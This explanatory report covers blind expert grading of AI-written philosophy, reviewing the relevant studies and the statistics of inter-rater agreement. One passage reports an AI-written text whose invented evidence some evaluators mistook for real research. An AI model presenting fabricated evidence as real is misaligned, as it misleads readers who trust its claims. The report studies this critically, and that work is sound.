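# Blind expert grading of AI-written philosophy and the limits set by expert disagreement

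## What is blind expert grading, and why use it to test AI on philosophy?

In blind expert grading, people who know a field score the quality of texts without knowing who wrote them. To test an AI system this way, researchers mix texts by a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of writing and produces text in reply to a prompt) with texts by people, and ask the expert graders to score them all on the same terms. If the graders can't tell who wrote which texts, a gap between the average AI score and the average human score is at least a rough estimate of a gap in quality.

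Philosophers now have practical reasons to want such an estimate. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) lists AI-written articles in peer-reviewed journals, AI-written referee reports, and journals flooded with AI-generated submissions. A proof checker can settle whether a machine's output is any good in mathematics, and a test suite often can in programming, but there is no comparable check for an essay on free will.

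### No answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why philosophy is hard to score. It calls a question "conceptual" if we have no realistic access to a true answer and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The main examples are ethics, free will and the nature of consciousness. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because researchers broadly agree on what would count as finding out. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In the theory of voting, for example, a proof can settle whether a list of axioms contradicts itself, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

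*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) measured how far philosophers disagree. In late 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers completed its survey about which views they accepted or leaned towards. On what makes actions right, 32.1% chose deontology (duties and rules come first), 30.6% consequentialism (only outcomes count) and 37.0% virtue ethics (character comes first), with some choosing more than one. When asked about abstract objects such as numbers, 38.4% said they exist and 41.9% said they don't. The survey also asked about Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not take a smaller, visible sum. Of the respondents, 31.2% would take only the closed box, 39.0% would take both the box and the visible sum, and the rest gave some other answer.

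They are no more united on method. About half (49.5%) counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29.0% rejected it.

Only 23% of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Respondents largely agreed on some questions, with 79.5% holding that the external world exists and that we can know about it. But an exam limited to such questions would leave out most of what philosophers argue about. An exam that treated the most popular answer as correct would measure conformity, and it would fail about six in ten of those who answered the question on Newcomb's problem.

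Graders can avoid this problem by assessing the arguments rather than the conclusions. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary exchange. Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob might object that our moral reactions in some cases, such as trolley problems, seem to depend on more than consequences, or that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. You can assess both objections without having made up your mind about utilitarianism. Both are sensible if Alice has said nothing to forestall them. If she has restricted her claim to finite cases, the objection about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant. The appeal to moral reactions challenges a more central part of her view, but it will always depend on intuitions that she may not share, whereas the problem of infinities is easy to state in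 a form that is hard to dispute.

Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't give a theoretical justification for the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They point out instead that philosophers have settled few of the big debates, but that both sides often recognise the same arguments as important and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is decent evidence that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve attention, but weaker evidence that two of them would give the same essay the same mark.

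### How a study runs

In blind expert grading, researchers collect answers to the same questions from people and from an AI system. They remove names and any formatting that might reveal the source, such as the headings and bullet points that models often use. Graders then score the texts without seeing one another's scores. After the grading is finished, the researchers unblind the texts, which means matching each score to its source, and compare the human and AI scores.

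In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe carrying out most of these steps once a year from 2023 to 2025. They began with 16 graders, who ranged from undergraduates to professors of philosophy. Each grader proposed at least two questions that seemed likely to separate human answers from machine ones. The group reviewed the proposals and wrote the rubric, the instructions on what to score and what each score means. Eleven philosophers with doctorates then each answered one randomly chosen question. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the first year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third) answered every question, in a fresh session each time so that no answer could influence the next. The researchers anonymised and mixed the answers, and the graders scored them from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative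 rigour, philosophical depth and originality.

The design is reasonable but has some gaps. Because each philosopher answered one question and the model answered all of them, the human and AI averages may not cover the same questions. Meng and colleagues also don't describe any attempt to make the answers similar in length or formatting. If some answers were noticeably longer and tidier than others, a grader could have used those differences to separate the human answers from the AI ones without assessing their arguments.

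One reason to hide the source of a text from graders is that a suspicion about who wrote it is hard to keep out of the verdict. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) describes a professor who rejected a journal submission believing that a machine had written it, though the editor was less sure. The paper may well have been bad, but an outsider can't separate the professor's opinion of the argument from their opinion of its origin. There was a similar split among Meng and colleagues' graders, who consistently denied in interviews that AI could do real philosophy but credited it with originality when they scored unlabelled answers, according to the published version of the study that Weinberg (2026) describes in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*.

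The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a respectable case for the other side in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), where he argues that authorship is itself evidence. Even if the wording is identical, a reader has better reason to take an article seriously if a respected colleague chose the words, guided by years of expertise, than if a model generated them and someone approved them with little scrutiny. I see no conflict with blind grading, as long as we are clear about which question we are asking.

 

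Schwitzgebel's point matters for deciding what to read and whom to trust, but blind grading deliberately withholds evidence of authorship to test how good a text is for a reader who has nothing else to go on. Publication is therefore no substitute for a blind verdict when the editors know the source. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published a mostly AI-written article in August 2026, but it did so knowingly, to start a debate about scholarship, as Linacre (2026) recounts in *Philosophically speaking*. Daily Nous reported later that month that the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content.

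Hiding a text's source is harder than deleting a name. Cooper and colleagues concealed the source from their graders after some early ratings, but concede that it was still often obvious when a language model had written something. Some of the graders had also written texts in the set, in a recognisable style, and their long pieces were almost always strong, so style alone would have been a fair guide to the score. AI judges, which are language models that score texts in place of human graders, may also recognise the writer. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a preprint in which the model Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified, from the text alone, who wrote 56% of a set of private peer reviews. Human graders are surely much worse at this, but removing names does not guarantee that an AI judge is blind to the source.

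The human texts need checking too. For *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), Noichl ran a detector on 11,954 published philosophy papers and got the 12% figure for 2026. That figure depends on the detector and threshold used, according to Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). Researchers who took their "human" essays from this year's journals would probably be comparing AI writing with a mix of human and AI writing. One remedy is to use older work. In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), a Durham University study, researchers treated essays as human if students had submitted them before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

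The choice of graders may also affect the results. In 2026, two philosophers launched a contest for essays written mainly by AI. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) raised the concern that the contest's panel leans towards technical areas of philosophy, where language models may do better. A panel of historians of philosophy might reward different essays.

### What graders read, and what they return

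Studies of this sort use three kinds of text: essays, objections and referee reports. An essay argues for a view at some length, so the grader has to weigh many things at once, such as whether the argument works, whether it is new, and whether the author knows the rival views. An objection gives the grader less to judge. Cooper and colleagues pair a position, a text that argues for something, with a critique written against it, and the grader judges how much the critique weakens the position. A referee report assesses somebody else's paper for a journal, so its grader has to know the paper too and judge whether the report found the faults that matter. People are already tempted to have AI write these reports. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes a report whose recipient didn't come to believe it was AI-written until some time after reading it.

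The form of the graders' verdict also varies, and the simplest is a mark. In the Durham study, five graders each marked the same 60 documents on a scale from 0 to 100. Each document contained five short essays. Because all five graders marked everything, a harsh grader lowered the AI and human averages alike. Marks let a researcher estimate the size of the gap between AI and human work, provided that 70 means much the same thing to every grader.

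Graders can instead rank texts or pick the better of two. This removes the problem of graders using scales differently, because a harsh grader and a generous one can still agree on which essay is better. But it discards information about how good each essay is. The best of five poor essays still comes first, and a contest open only to AI-written essays doesn't show how the winner compares with a human philosopher's work.

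Graders can also be asked to guess the source of a text. In an early example, researchers asked people to tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own answers from those of a GPT-3 model. According to the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), experts did better than chance but worse than expected, and non-experts found the task harder still. Results like this measure imitation. A model could fool the guessers by copying a philosopher's mannerisms perfectly while arguing badly, or it could write better than any of the humans in a style that gave it away at once. Guesses are more useful as a check on the blinding. If graders who have finished scoring can reliably name the source, their scores may reflect what they think of AI.

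### One text, several marks

Even perfect blinding doesn't remove the central difficulty, which is that every mark depends partly on the grader. If two experts give the same essay different marks, the difference can't come from the essay.

One of Cooper and colleagues' critiques shows how much expert graders can disagree. It challenges the view that being poor does not make anyone less free, only less able to use their freedom, because a person becomes unfree only when other people actively interfere. Its example is two imaginary people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed soon after birth. According to the critique, both live with the same constraint, so it is odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Four graders gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. They agreed completely that it addressed the centre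 of the position, but disagreed about whether it succeeded because some found the example more compelling than others did.

This disagreement was unusually persistent, one of three that stayed large after the graders had spent hours discussing a test set of 52 critiques. But if a study had only one grader for each text, the critique would look weak if it went to the grader who gave it 0.35 and fairly strong if it went to any of the others. If a different grader scored a human critique of the same quality, the AI and human scores could differ by 0.35 or more even though the two critiques were equally good.

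Graders' scores differ partly because of severity, a grader's tendency to score everything lower or higher than colleagues do, and partly because of the grader's bottom-line view, meaning their own answer to the question under discussion. Some of the variation is chance, since the same person might give a different score next week. Averaging over several graders reduces all three effects, but how many graders a study needs depends on its inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the texts. Where that share is low, even a perfect performer can score only so well, because no text can satisfy every expert when the experts disagree.

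## What happened when experts marked AI-written essays without being told the source?

Few researchers have asked experts to grade AI-written philosophy blind, and most of those who did tested models now several generations old. The AI answers in those older studies often earned respectable marks, and graders were poor at identifying them. In what seems to be the only published blind comparison with a 2025 model, the model scored higher than philosophers with doctorates. Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison on full research papers, although a contest and a journal's experiment came close in 2026.

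### Models from before 2025

The oldest of these studies tested how well a model could imitate Daniel Dennett. In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). They asked Dennett ten questions on topics such as consciousness, free will and God, and collected four answers to each from the model. Dennett's answers were between 40 and 122 words long.

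The researchers discarded machine answers that ended too early, one that described Dennett in the third person, and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for sounding good. Two of the questions took 16 and 22 attempts to produce four usable answers each. The researchers also standardised the quotation marks and dashes so that typography wouldn't reveal the author.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick his. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing and the 80% or more that the researchers had predicted. Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, more than half of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, did about as well, at 48%. A third group, of 98 people who mostly had never heard of Dennett, tried to pick the answer written by a real philosopher. They were right 24% of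 the time, which isn't reliably better than guessing.

The 51% figure slightly overstates the experts' ability to tell Dennett's answers from the model's. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, scoring 80% and 76%, and some participants had noticed that Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames. The experts averaged about 44% on the other eight questions.

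The experts' mistakes show that this kind of test rewards typical answers, sometimes over the ones the philosopher actually gave. When the question was whether a robot could have beliefs, 11 of the 25 experts chose the same machine answer and only 5 chose Dennett's, which was partly a joke about having a baby instead. On free will, 11 chose a machine answer that made a standard compatibilist point, and 8 chose Dennett's. (Compatibilists, including Dennett, think we can be free even if physical forces determine everything we do.) The experts also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like Dennett, and his own answers averaged 3.73 against 2.34 for the model's. These ratings don't measure quality, because a brilliant answer that Dennett would never have given deserved a 1.

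In *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* (2024), Farazouli, Cerratto-Pargman and colleagues had 24 university teachers from four departments in the humanities and social sciences grade answers to take-home exam questions without knowing which were written by students and which by ChatGPT. Between 37.5% and 85.7% of the ChatGPT answers passed, depending on the department. Stockholm University's summary of the findings, also titled *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* (2023), gives the low figure for education and the high one for philosophy.

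The study is too small to show that ChatGPT was better at philosophy than at education studies, or that philosophers mark leniently. It had 24 teachers in four departments, an average of six per department. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are six passes out of seven and three out of eight, though multiples of those would also fit. If the counts were that small, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in eight. The departments presumably also set different questions and had different standards for a pass.

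A pass is also a low standard. The teachers praised the language of the ChatGPT answers and found them creative, but criticised their arguments, use of references and relevance to the course. A philosophy teacher could easily pass an essay with all those faults and still think it weak.

*Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, from Durham, is the largest of the early studies. Its essays come from a module called Physics in Society, and many are philosophy of science. Students had to say whether physics rests on facts that follow from observation, whether Karl Popper or Thomas Kuhn described physics more accurately, and whether we have any reason to trust current theories given that most past ones failed. Other questions were historical, such as how the understanding of electricity changed over two centuries.

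Students wrote 30 of the 60 scripts and GPT-4 wrote the other 30, with five essays in each script. The essays averaged just under 300 words, and the student and GPT-4 essays were almost identical in length. All five graders had worked on the module before. The student scripts averaged 66.9 out of 100 and the GPT-4 scripts averaged 65.7. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in nine (p = 0.107), so the researchers reported no significant difference.

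The averages for each grader are more informative than the overall result:

| Grader | GPT-4 scripts | Student scripts | Students' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.07 | 64.23 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 66.33 | 67.43 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 61.37 | 62.80 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 72.53 | 73.30 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 65.33 | 66.53 | 1.20 |

All five graders gave the students' essays slightly higher marks on average than the AI's. But the graders differed from one another much more than the two groups of essays did, with about eleven marks between the most generous grader and the harshest. These differences in severity didn't favour either group, but they made a small gap harder to detect because the main test pooled all 300 marks and treated the variation between graders as noise.

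A more serious problem is that the graders didn't agree about which scripts were good. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual statistic for inter-rater reliability, is 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when their marks are unrelated. Here it was -0.053 or 0.035, depending on how it was calculated. The Durham researchers wrote that five independent graders had "unanimously" found no discernible difference in quality between the AI and human essays. But with agreement this low, the marks contain almost no shared information about the quality of any script, so they are weak evidence that the AI and human essays were equally good.

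The researchers also helped GPT-4 by rewriting each exam question ten times, drawing on the syllabus for ideas. Students had to answer "Is there a satisfactory interpretation of quantum mechanics?", but in one version GPT-4 was asked to examine the de Broglie-Bohm theory as an alternative to the mainstream interpretations. Finding a good angle on a broad question is a large part of writing a philosophy essay, and the researchers had done some of this work for GPT-4.

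GPT-3, the early ChatGPT and GPT-4 have been superseded, so their marks are a poor guide to what a current model would get. But the study designs would have the same problems today.

### What newer models have scored

In the 2025 round of blind grading by Meng and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 4.35 out of 5 and the human experts scored 3.91. The result is more striking because the graders had proposed questions they expected to separate people from machines, so the choice of questions should have favoured the philosophers, if it favoured anyone.

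The gap is still weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was the better philosopher. Only eleven philosophers wrote answers, each to one question, so lowering a single answer's score by two points would lower the human average by 0.18. The philosophers had no obvious reason to take as much care as they would over their own papers. The graders included undergraduates, who may be more easily impressed than specialists by fluent summaries of familiar positions. A cautious reading is that by 2025 a model could write short answers to philosophical questions that a mixed panel liked at least as much as answers from people with doctorates.

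Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.5, but blind marks from philosophers for those models are hard to find. In October 2026, Weinberg said that efforts to test AI's capacity for philosophical research were still under way. Experts have also rated AI-written objections and referee reports, but those are different tasks from writing an essay.

### Research-level work

The most visible of these efforts is the AI Philosophy Competition, a contest for mainly AI-written essays. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore launched it to gauge AI's philosophical abilities publicly. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. They could guide the AI system but had to report how they produced each essay. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers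 plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The panel includes well-known philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. First prize is $3,000, with another $5,000 set aside for creative methods. The call for entries doesn't include a marking scheme or mention any human essays for comparison.

Every entry is AI-generated, so the graders know the source that blind grading is supposed to hide. This does little harm to the ranking, because any prejudice against AI applies to all the entries. It matters much more for a verdict such as "this is as good as what philosophers publish". Leiter Reports described two possible outcomes: the panel might find the essays not very good, or it might judge that AI-assisted work in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, was as good as the real thing. With no human entries, the graders could reach the second verdict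 only by comparing the essays with human work they remembered.

Still, if several of these philosophers said that a good journal should publish the winning essay, knowing that an AI system had written it, that would be strong evidence that such an essay is possible, because prejudice would probably have pushed them the other way. It would be much weaker evidence of what models usually write, because the winner will be the best entry from people who could discard as many bad drafts as they liked. The reports on method should help, since an essay produced from a single instruction is better evidence about the model than one that an entrant steered for weeks. The organisers could have learned even more by including a few unpublished human essays among the entries.

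Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong, the named author of the mostly AI-written article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, made a large contribution to it. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the prose, and Anthropic's model Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his part to that of a heavy-handed supervisor who writes with a PhD student.

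Svensson (2026) says in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?") that the article came with a report on how Goldstein had worked with Claude. The journal's editors knew that the text was Claude's, but neither Svensson nor Linacre mentions whether the referees did. If they didn't, specialists recommended a largely AI-written paper on the text alone, which would make this the most demanding blind test that AI-written philosophy has yet passed. If they did know, their advice may partly reflect whether they thought the experiment was worth running. Either way, it was one paper, and a decision to publish doesn't show how it compares with the others that the journal accepted.

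Readers' reactions are even harder to interpret. Goldstein's post about the article drew more than 340 comments, and Svensson reports that many critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsily written. These critics knew who had written it, and Svensson fairly points out that such faults are not new in philosophy.

The later ban on AI-authored content shouldn't count as a judgment that Claude's work was poor either. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes Seth Lazar, an associate editor, who wrote that journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. This would be a reason to exclude Claude's work even if it were superb.

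### How often graders recognise AI text

All of these comparisons depend on graders not knowing which texts are AI-written. The available figures suggest that graders usually don't know, but that they guess better than chance.

After marking, the Durham researchers' graders guessed whether a student or AI had written each script. The five graders were right 68%, 67%, 63%, 57% and 57% of the time, where random guessing would be right half the time. They were more likely to suspect AI when they saw em dashes or numbered points. Their confidence was only a rough guide to their accuracy, since students had written a third of the scripts they called "definitely AI". One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, classified 59 of the same 60 scripts correctly.

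Results from other fields are similar. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 review of such experiments, describes a 2025 study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In two smaller studies from surgery, each with eight reviewers, the reviewers struggled to tell AI from human writing or couldn't do it at all. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used 50 human and 50 AI essays from applicants with similar profiles. Most graders could tell the two kinds apart, though imperfectly, but one gave nearly every essay the same score for how likely it was to be AI-written.

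Graders who tell AI scripts from student scripts with about 60% accuracy may still recognise enough of them to bias the results. A grader who is right 68% of the time performs like someone who recognises 36% of the scripts and flips a coin for the rest. The Durham graders' average accuracy, about 62%, corresponds to recognising about a quarter. If they had taken five marks off each AI script they recognised, GPT-4's average would have fallen by about 1.2 marks, which is the students' entire lead. Nothing suggests that they did so, but the lead is small enough that a mild prejudice in a minority of cases could account for it.

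Asking graders about authorship before they finish marking can also affect their marks. The Durham graders guessed the author only after marking, so the request couldn't influence their marks. The graders of the admissions essays rated quality and likely authorship for each essay in turn, so from the second essay onwards they knew they would have to look for signs of AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the authorship question until all the essays have been marked.

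Blinding is even harder if the grader is an AI. In the preprint on unmasking peer reviewers that Weinberg describes, leading models could also tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it and, if it was an AI, which company made the model. An AI judge with this ability might well recognise essays written by its own company's models.

### What suspicion does to a mark

The Swedish teachers did not know the source of each answer, but they knew that some were machine-written, and this changed how they marked. They told the researchers that they had assessed the answers differently from usual. Farazouli and colleagues found signs that the teachers had marked the student answers down, and according to Stockholm University they were harder on flaws of structure and style in those answers. The teachers suspected several of the student answers of being machine-made, but only 14% to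 23% of the ChatGPT answers.

In this study, some of the harm from graders' suspicion of AI fell on the students. If graders mark clumsy human prose more strictly because they are looking for AI, the human average falls and the AI looks better by comparison. One way to check for this would be to compare the marks with those the same student essays received in ordinary teaching, before anyone mentioned AI. Another would be to give a second panel only human essays, tell half of its graders that some might be AI-written, and see whether that half marks lower.

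Readers of the same text can also disagree about what is in it. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports that about 54% of evaluators preferred a human-written text to an AI-written one, about 25% preferred the AI text, and about 20% criticised both. The experiment used only one text of each kind, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI writing in general. The evaluators' mistakes are more interesting, because people on each side overlooked a serious fault in the text they favoured. Those who preferred the human text mistook its off-topic passages for smooth, logical writing, and those who thought the AI text at least as good mistook its invented evidence for real research.

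*The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines attribution bias in how people and AI systems evaluate literary style. Attribution bias is a change in the verdict caused by the name attached to a text. When no name is attached, readers may favour the AI's writing. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that people couldn't distinguish AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Philosophers' judgements of arguments may be more reliable than the average reader's judgements of poems, but it would be rash to assume so without a test.

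Meng and colleagues' graders credited the AI with originality in their blind scores but denied in interviews that it had any. Over the three years of interviews, they first resisted the technology, then accepted it as a tool, and later raised a more principled objection that it lacks understanding, embodiment and responsibility. Weinberg considers two explanations for the mismatch and suspects both are partly right. One is that the philosophers were stubbornly changing their standards. The other, which the researchers prefer, is that the study made them think harder about which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human.

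The interviews and the scores may contradict each other less than they seem to. A philosopher can give an answer a high mark for originality and still deny that whatever produced it is a philosopher, just as someone can admire a chess program's move without thinking that the program enjoys the game. But the interviews and the scores measure different things, and a researcher who had only interviewed these philosophers would have badly misjudged how they would mark the work.

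### Whether authorship should count

Schwitzgebel's case in Daily Nous for treating authorship as evidence goes beyond trusting a respected colleague's choice of words. He thinks journals increasingly provide evidence about evidence. A reader who sees an article in *Noûs* or *Ethics* knows, before opening it, that several experts with unusually demanding standards thought it worthy. Expert authorship provides similar evidence at an earlier stage, because someone who has spent years on the subject thought this argument, out of all those they might have made, was worth writing down.

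Nobody can check every argument in full, so readers have to rely on signs of quality such as the author's name. For a grader comparing AI and human work, relying on them would be circular. If graders expect less from AI and let that expectation affect their marks, the AI essays will score lower even if they are just as good, and the researchers will have measured the graders' prejudice. Someone has to judge the texts without the names before we can know how much the names should count. Schwitzgebel's own Dennett experiment depended on hiding them.

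He has identified a real weakness in blind grading, though. Readers often rely on trust in the author for things they have no time to check. A philosopher reading a colleague's paper will usually assume that a quotation from Kant is genuine and that a cited article defends the view attributed to it. Graders who don't know the author lose that assurance and can mistake invented evidence for real data, as some readers did. The obvious remedy is for researchers to check the references and quotations in every text, human and AI, before grading starts and give the graders the results.

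Originality is harder to check in advance. Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran their model's answers through the plagiarism checker Turnitin, which found 5% overlap with its database and Dennett's works. They also searched Dennett's writings for strings of six or more words that matched the model's answers and found 21, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". But a search for matching words can't find a borrowed idea in new wording, and a grader who doesn't know the literature well may give the essay credit for that idea.

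## How is agreement between graders measured?

Suppose an expert gives an essay 66 out of 100. Statisticians usually treat a mark like this as a sum of parts. Say the average mark over all essays and graders is 62, and this essay is 6 marks better than average. The grader is severe, which lowers the mark by 4, but loves the essay's central thought experiment, which raises it by 3. The grader also happened to be tired that afternoon, and this chance effect lowers the mark by 1.

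Researchers can't separate these parts in a single mark, but they can estimate how much each part varies if several graders score the same essays. They estimate severity from each grader's average mark, and quality from each essay's average across all the graders. The remaining variation combines chance with graders' particular reactions to particular essays. According to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark's *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, researchers can't separate these two if each grader scores each essay only once. Separating them would require graders to mark the same essays again, preferably after forgetting their first marks.

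Both kinds of disagreement seem to occur in philosophy. When Cooper and colleagues' graders differed widely about how correct a critique was, a grader had often just misjudged the proportion of true claims, and discussion usually settled it. But the split over the two imaginary people without legs remained after hours of discussion. A second reading might correct a slip, but a grader who finds an example unconvincing will probably still find it unconvincing a month later.

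In these calculations, a text's "quality" is the average score it would get from everyone who could have served as a grader. If philosophers in general overrate fluent prose, fluency counts as quality. Because graders can agree closely and all be wrong, Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are meant to.

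### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is a ratio of variances, where a variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. In its basic form:

ICC = quality variance ÷ (quality variance + severity variance + variance from reactions and chance)

If these three variances are 36, 16 and 48, the ICC is 36 ÷ 100, or 0.36. About a third of the variation in single marks comes from the essays, and the rest comes from differences between graders and from chance.

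Whether differences in severity should count in the total variance depends on what the marks are for. Suppose one grader gives three essays 50, 60 and 70, and another gives them 40, 50 and 60. They agree perfectly about the order of the essays and the gaps between them. The consistency ICC leaves severity out of the total, so it is 1 here. The absolute-agreement ICC counts severity as error and is 0.67. The ten-point difference doesn't matter if the marks only decide which essay wins a prize, but if the pass mark is 55, the middle essay passes with one grader and fails with the other. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both figures when graders differ systematically, because the gap between the figures shows the difference in severity.

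Consistency is enough for comparing AI and human essays if every grader marks every essay, as the Durham graders did. But when different graders mark different essays, differences in their severity have to count as error even in the consistency ICC, as ten Hove and colleagues show. These differences count for more when the essays have fewer graders in common, and the two ICCs are identical if no two essays share a grader. If each essay has only one grader, researchers can't calculate an ICC, because they can't tell whether a high mark reflects a good essay or a generous grader.

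Researchers also have to say whether they mean the reliability of one grader or of a panel's average. With three graders per essay, averaging shrinks the 64 units of unwanted variance in the example to about 21, and the absolute-agreement ICC rises from 0.36 to 0.63. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a blind comparison of AI answers about spinal surgery, reports an ICC for answer quality of 0.52 for a single grader and 0.77 for the average of three. For relevance, the figures were 0.15 and 0.35. Each pair of figures comes from the same scores, so the higher one doesn't mean the graders agreed more. A reader who saw only the 0.77 could easily think that any two of these graders would give similar marks. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms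 of the ICC and ask researchers to specify which they used.

An estimated ICC can be negative, as one of the Durham study's was, although a share of variance can't be less than zero. Researchers estimate the quality variance by taking the variation between the essays' average marks and subtracting the variation that the graders' disagreement alone would produce. If the averages vary less than that, the result falls below zero. A small negative value like Durham's is best read as an ICC of about zero.

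### Percentage agreement and kappa

Graders sometimes return a verdict, such as pass or fail, rather than a mark. The obvious statistic is then the percentage of texts on which they agree. Suppose two graders judge 100 essays like this:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Grader A fails | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 76 essays out of 100, but chance alone would produce about 60% agreement. Each grader passes 72% of the essays. If they assigned those passes at random, both would pass an essay 51.8% of the time (0.72 × 0.72) and both would fail it 7.8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28).

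Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.76 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.40. The graders agreed 16 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 40.

Kappa depends heavily on how many essays pass. Suppose the graders still agree on 76 essays, but both pass 74 of them and both fail 2. They still disagree on the other 24, with each passing 12 of them. Each grader now passes 86% of the essays, so chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to almost zero. Hallgren calls this the prevalence problem and considers such kappas misleadingly low.

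The agreement score of zero is defensible, though, because the graders' verdicts share no information about which essays are bad. Each grader failed 14 essays, and they had only two in common, which is what we'd expect if they had chosen at random. They do agree that about 86% of the essays deserve to pass, which might be enough for a researcher who only wanted the pass rate.

Critics also dispute how Cohen estimated chance agreement, since real graders don't give passes at random. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* discusses an increasingly popular alternative from the statistician Kilem Gwet. Two researchers using different methods can therefore report different chance-corrected figures for the same verdicts.

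### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's original kappa needs exactly two graders who both judge every text, and few panels work like that. In LMCA, the set of rated critiques that Cooper and colleagues assembled, one grader scored 946 of the 951 critiques and the other five scored between 25 and 211 each. Krippendorff's alpha can handle several graders and missing scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

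alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers calculate the observed disagreement by comparing every pair of scores given to the same text. A critique with four scores gives six pairs, and a critique with only one score gives none. They calculate the expected disagreement by pairing scores from the whole collection, regardless of text. Two verdicts either match or don't. For marks, researchers usually square the difference, so a gap of 20 counts four times as much as a gap of 10. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

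For the 100 essays in the table, the observed disagreement is 0.24 and the expected disagreement is 0.405, so alpha is 0.41, almost the same as kappa. But on a popular scale that Hallgren quotes, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". The same verdicts could therefore get either label depending on which coefficient is reported, which makes the numbers more useful than the labels. Krippendorff is much stricter and suggests discounting conclusions that rest on values below 0.67.

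### Why similar essays lower the ICC

The same graders can produce a much higher ICC with one set of essays than with another. In the earlier example, the quality variance was 36 and the unwanted variance was 64, which gave an ICC of 0.36. If the same graders mark essays from a selective graduate seminar, where everyone writes well, the quality variance might be only 9. With errors as large as before, the ICC would drop to 9 ÷ (9 + 64), or about 0.12, because the essays differ less in quality.

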